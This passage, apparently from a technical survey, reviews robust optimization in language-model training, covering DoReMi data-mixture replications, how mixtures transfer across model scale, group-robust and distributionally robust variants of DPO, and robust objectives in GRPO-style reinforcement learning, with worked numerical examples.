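Other tests gave similar results. In *DoGE* (2023), DoReMi beat equal weights when its auxiliary models trained for 50,000 steps but not for 10,000. Using GPT-2 Medium on SlimPajama, *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy over nine tasks of 35.4% for equal weights, 36.5% for DoReMi and 37.9% for its own method. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DoReMi and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6 billion and on 30 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Compared with the default proportions, DoReMi improved both perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test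 of knowledge. The methods ranked the same for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens.

Other teams have also found that DoReMi improves on default proportions, but only when they recompute the weights for their own setup. They have not reproduced the size of the original gain, and none of these comparisons used a model as large as 8 billion parameters. The gain over equal weights is smaller and less reliable.

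The reference model is one reason results vary. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) ran DoReMi with three sets of reference weights. At the largest computing budget, the loss on a set of programming problems was 1.20 when the reference weights were proportional to the size of each source, and 3.74 when they were equal. Developers who use DoReMi therefore still have to choose a sensible mixture at the start.

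### Whether a mixture suits a larger model

DoReMi saves computing power only if a mixture found with a small model also suits a large one. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that the model's size, its architecture, the tokenizer and the amount of data can all change the best mixture weights. *AutoScale* (2024) showed the effect of the amount of data by optimizing one mixture for 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion, and their ranking reversed between the two budgets.

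Later work also finds that the best mixture changes with scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a formula to small training runs and uses it to choose the mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with more general-knowledge text and less mathematics and code. However, *MergeMix* (2026) found that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 16-billion-parameter model and beat a hand-tuned mixture. That test only doubled the model size and covered a late stage of pretraining, whereas DoReMi's main experiment increased the model size almost thirty times.

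Some developers have replaced worst-case optimization with direct prediction of how well a data mixture will perform. *Olmix* (2026) describes the procedure used in developing the Olmo 3 language models. The procedure trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a formula that predicts their scores on a set of tasks, and searches for the best mixture under a penalty for departing from the natural proportions. This requires more small training runs than DoReMi's two, but it optimizes for the scores the developer cares about.

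*GRAPE* (2025) keeps a robust objective but applies it to target tasks. It uses one set of weights for the sources and another for the tasks, so sources that help with a hard task can get a larger share of the training data. This avoids DoReMi's assumption that training on a source helps only with that source, but the developer has to name the tasks in advance.

### Preferences that differ between people

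After pretraining, developers usually train a model on comparisons in which a person has marked one of two answers to a prompt x as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π_θ the model being trained, π_ref the model before this stage, and σ the logistic function. The margin m is positive when training has increased the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

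*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the Group DRO objective to this loss, with groups of people instead of groups of images. Suppose 80% of users prefer short answers, 20% prefer long ones, and the prompt does not indicate who is asking. Ordinary DPO learns to favour the short answer with 80% probability, so the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The group-robust solution is 50%, with a loss of 0.69 for both. This treats the groups equally but gives neither the answers it wants. The model needs information about the user to do better, as with the missing language column in the census data. An earlier approach discussed in the same paper provides this information by putting the group's preferences in the prompt.

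*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does not require groups. It puts a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) or a KL ball (KLDPO) around the joint distribution of prompts, answer pairs and preference labels. All three can therefore shift, although KLDPO can only reweight the recorded comparisons.

KLDPO is particularly vulnerable to wrong labels because it weights each comparison in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the loss. If the model favours the better answer with a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the label is right and 2.13 when the answers are swapped. At τ = 1, the mislabelled comparison therefore gets e² = 7.4 times as much weight as the correct one. For a margin m, the ratio is exp(m/τ), so it grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026)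 also warns that the distance used by the Wasserstein version may not match what people consider similar answers, and that caution can lower average usefulness.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers shifts in the prompts. Its ambiguity set is a total variation ball, in which the opponent may move a fraction ρ of the weight from easy examples to hard ones. With the five losses 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 and ρ = 10%, the worst-case loss is 5.3, while the average is 4.4. The experiments train on one collection of preferences, Unified-Feedback, and test on others, including RewardBench. This is a harder test than changing the proportions of known groups. If the training and test collections share no prompts, their total variation distance is 1, so no ball with ρ below 1 contains the test distribution and the DRO guarantee does not apply. Any gain on the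 new prompts then has to come from what the model learned, as in Oren and colleagues' test on hotel reviews.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes answers to problems, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts the prompts into bins, for example by their current difficulty for the model, and treats each bin as a group. It builds on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a "group" is instead several answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

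This comparison limits how much reweighting can help with the hardest problems. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers will get all eight wrong about 92% of the time. A worst-case objective based on raw error would put its weight on these same prompts.

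*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) addresses this by accounting for each task's improvement when it sets the weights, and by adjusting the sampling so that tasks with higher weights contribute more to training. The method raised performance on the worst task while average accuracy stayed competitive. The paper claims robustness only for tasks in the training mixture and leaves other tasks for future work. Its result is therefore comparable to a gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the test groups also appear in training, and does not show robustness to a new domain such as an unseen hospital.

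*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) tests its method under distribution shift on mathematics and coding problems. The method extends one that assigns a reward to each token, and applies KL and χ² ambiguity sets to short spans of the model's answers. The paper reports that the robust step makes results on the shifted problems more consistent and preserves the original method's advantage over DPO. The ambiguity sets contain no new kinds of problem, so the DRO guarantee does not cover this improvement.
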